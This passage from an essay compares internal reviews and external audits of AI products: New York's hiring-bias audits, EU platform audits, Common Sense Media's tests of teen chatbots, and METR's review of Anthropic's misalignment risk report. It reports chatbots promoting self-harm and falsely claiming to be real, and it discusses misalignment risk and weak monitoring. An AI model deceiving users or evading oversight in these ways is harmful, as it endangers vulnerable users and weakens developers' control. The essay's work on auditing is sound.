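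The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and asking for demonstrations of their tools.

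The Comptroller's work was a productive external audit. Unlike the employers' auditors, the Comptroller did not depend on the audited body for future business. The staff also found the other 16 problems by repeating the agency's work instead of relying on the agency's description of it.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires designated platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the risk assessments that Article 34 requires. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it will not.

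These rules are stricter than New York's. An auditor cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the Act doesn't specify how thorough a risk assessment has to be, so auditors have considerable freedom to choose the standard they judge it by.

The audits have produced concrete recommendations, such as those on risk assessment that Google published with its responses, but they have not ensured that platforms cover the most serious risks. Despite yearly audits, X left Grok out of its risk reports, and Meta did too little about scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings. Either the auditors did not press these points or the companies did not act on them.

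A yearly audit is also too slow to protect the first users of a new feature. The first designated platforms came under the rules in August 2023 and published their audits in November 2024. If ChatGPT follows the same timetable after its deadline in January 2027, the public will see its first audit around April 2028.

### Common Sense Media's tests of assistants for teenagers

Consumer groups can publish much faster because they don't need permission. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, advised in August 2025 that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI, which was open to users as young as 13. Its testers found that Meta AI readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and misled teenagers by claiming to be real. According to the full assessment, the chatbot could offer supportive language and crisis resources, but sometimes failed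 to do so even when a teenager explicitly described self-harm.

Eight days later, the group rated two versions of Google's Gemini assistant "High Risk", one for children under 13 and one with protections for teenagers. It objected in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) that both appeared to be the adult product with extra safety features, rather than products designed for children from the start. A company's own reviewers may find this objection hard to raise, because someone senior has usually decided to base the children's version on the adult one before they test it.

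Business Standard (2025) reports that Google added safeguards after the tests and admitted that some of Gemini's responses "weren't working as intended". Google also disputed parts of the method and said some features in the report were not available to users under 18. According to *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens*, Google said it could not review the prompts the testers had used.

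If Google couldn't see the prompts, it had a fair complaint, because a company can't reproduce a fault without knowing what caused it. But if testers hand over every prompt, the company can correct only those answers. A tester could instead share most of the prompts and keep the rest for a second test. If the product improves on the shared prompts but not on the others, the company has corrected individual answers without fixing the underlying problem.

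It is harder to say what the tests changed at Meta. The company restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers at about the same time, but its content standards had leaked earlier that month, and politicians were already demanding answers. Common Sense Media's tests may have added to the pressure, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the leak.

Common Sense Media later tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support, using teenagers' accounts. It acknowledged that companies had worked on suicide prevention, but reported systematic failures with other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Companies may concentrate on the failures that attract the most publicity, and outsiders would then do well to test for less obvious ones.

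In 2026, Common Sense Media still listed Meta AI as an "unacceptable" risk and Gemini for under-13s as "high" risk. It rated ChatGPT 5 "high", up from "moderate" for an earlier version. The new version may be worse for teenagers, or the testers may have become stricter or better at finding faults.

Tests like these are good at finding common failures. Suppose a consumer group tried the message summariser with 50 accounts for four weeks, at ten summaries a day per account, and collected 14,000 summaries. If the tool misattributed a message in 1 summary in 100, the testers would see about 140 examples and could publish a damning report. But they would have only a 13% chance of seeing any of the serious errors that occur once in 100,000 summaries, so a good rating would be little evidence that the tool doesn't make them.

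### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Common Sense Media's testers saw only what a user sees. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read an internal report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and ran no tests of their own. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concerns the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe, not the safety of a consumer feature, but it illustrates what an outsider can learn from unpublished documents.

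Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. METR's reviewers made the same best guess, but they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

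How long a safety conclusion holds depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model may not be safe. Similarly, an auditor might agree that the summariser is safe, but only because few people discuss medicine in the app. The company would then need a new review if a hospital began sending its instructions through the app.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and its feedback did not change the conclusions. For the next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

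### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

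Payment can influence audits even when every auditor sincerely believes in its own standards. If a company can choose among ten auditors, one known for reporting long lists of failures will get less work, and the lenient ones will survive. Pooled funding would help only if somebody other than the company also chose the auditor, because a company that pays into a common fund and then picks its favourite firm has nearly as much influence as before.

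Financial auditing has faced the same problem for much longer. Casper and colleagues explain that US auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards, and that the law restricts conflicts of interest. The companies still pay their auditors, but an auditor who does poor work can lose the right to practise.

Accreditation could give AI auditors a similar reason to be careful. It exists in part for ISO/IEC 42001, since a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. An accreditation scheme for product audits would need to do more than check auditors' qualifications, because the auditor that used random scores might have passed a written exam on statistics. It would also have to repeat a sample of auditors' work, as the Comptroller did in New York, and publish how often they missed something.

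### Standards for a useful audit

Even an honest, skilled auditor may have no agreed test to apply. Some auditors have tried to develop their own. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria for New York's bias audits that cover governance and risk assessment as well as impact ratios, because a calculation alone can miss much of the harm. These criteria improve on the legal minimum, but if each auditor writes its own, a company can choose the easiest set.

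The most detailed recent proposal is Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use the word assurance for a review that takes place throughout development and is meant to improve the system, whereas they associate audits with checking finished products for violations. Their prototype has four steps:

1. Identify the people responsible for the system, those who use it and those it affects.
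2. Interview them about each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring, and collect the data, code and documents.
3. Grade each part of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The process and its results get separate grades.
4. Give the whole system one of four overall ratings and write a report with recommendations.

One of the overall ratings is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is useful because an auditor denied evidence by the company could publish that as the result, and the company could not present the audit as approval.

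Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a document-labelling tool that a large private firm had already abandoned. From interviews with four employees, they learned that managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and that the team had not properly consulted the people who would use the tool. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A reviewer who had asked about this at the start could have saved the firm the cost of building it. The other system was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. An employee who used it wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

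The evidence for the method is still thin. In both pilots, Kim and colleagues tried the interviews but did not collect the data, test results or documents, so they did not try the half of the method that examines results. They also interviewed six experts, who mostly liked the framework. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such a review, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, which includes most chat assistants. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, paid for part of the research.

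Until auditors share a standard, a weak audit can do more harm than none because people trust it. One of New York's bias audits used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". A software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. A job applicant who reads that claim has less reason to complain than one who knows that nobody has checked.

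### Late and secret results

Züger, State and Winter (2026) note in *Impact Matters!* that an audit can take place before a system is in use, during its design or afterwards. Their own method is for systems already in use. New York requires the audit before an employer uses a tool, but at that point the employer has no hiring data from it, which is one reason auditors turn to test data and other companies' records. An outside auditor of the summariser would have the same difficulty before launch, and could only check the design and run tests on invented chats.

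It would therefore make sense for an auditor to examine the release criteria, the test plan and the main design decisions before launch, then return after three months to compare the company's predictions with its complaints and usage records. The company would know from the start that the auditor would check its predictions.

Secrecy is harder to resolve because some of it is justified. Instructions for getting past a child safety filter should stay private until the company has fixed the filter. But a company can describe almost anything embarrassing as commercially sensitive. Public results can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. They want a public register, a standard format and a rule that companies keep old audits available. METR set a better example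 in May 2026, when it published both the original and the updated version of an earlier review of Anthropic, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

Uninvited testers can publish what they like, but their testing carries legal risks. A chatbot's terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and an adult who poses as a 13-year-old may break the rules on false accounts. The company could close the account or threaten to sue. Many researchers therefore want a legal safe harbour, a guarantee that companies cannot punish people who test in good faith, protect users' data and report dangerous faults privately first. A company can make this promise itself, but it could withdraw it after an unflattering report, so legislation would be more reliable.

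A company's promise is not enough for the most serious tests, because creating sexual images of children is a crime even when the purpose is to find out whether an image generator will refuse. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised organisations carry out such checks. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Neither measure would help a parent or journalist who wants to test a talking teddy bear.

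### Which kind of review can answer which question

The answers below assume that internal reviewers are competent and that external auditors can see the relevant documents as well as the product.

| Question | Who answers it better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Could a change to the design prevent this harm? | Internal review | Staff see the plan while it is still cheap to change |
| How often do users act on a wrong summary? | Internal review | The company can observe real use and run experiments |
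| Which recent change caused a fault? | Internal review | Staff have the earlier versions and the original test results |
| Are the company's own rules acceptable? | External audit | The auditor does not have to accept the rules as the standard |
| Does the product do what the company tells the public? | External audit | The auditor can publish a contradiction |
| Which of several competing products is safer for a teenager? | External audit | One tester can give them all the same test |
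| Did managers overrule a serious objection? | External audit | Staff may know the answer but be unable to publish it |
| How often will a very rare error injure someone? | Neither, before launch | It depends on how millions of people use the feature |
| How will years of use affect a child? | Neither, before launch | Nobody has used the feature for years |
| How much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits? | Neither | Evidence can inform this judgement but cannot settle it |
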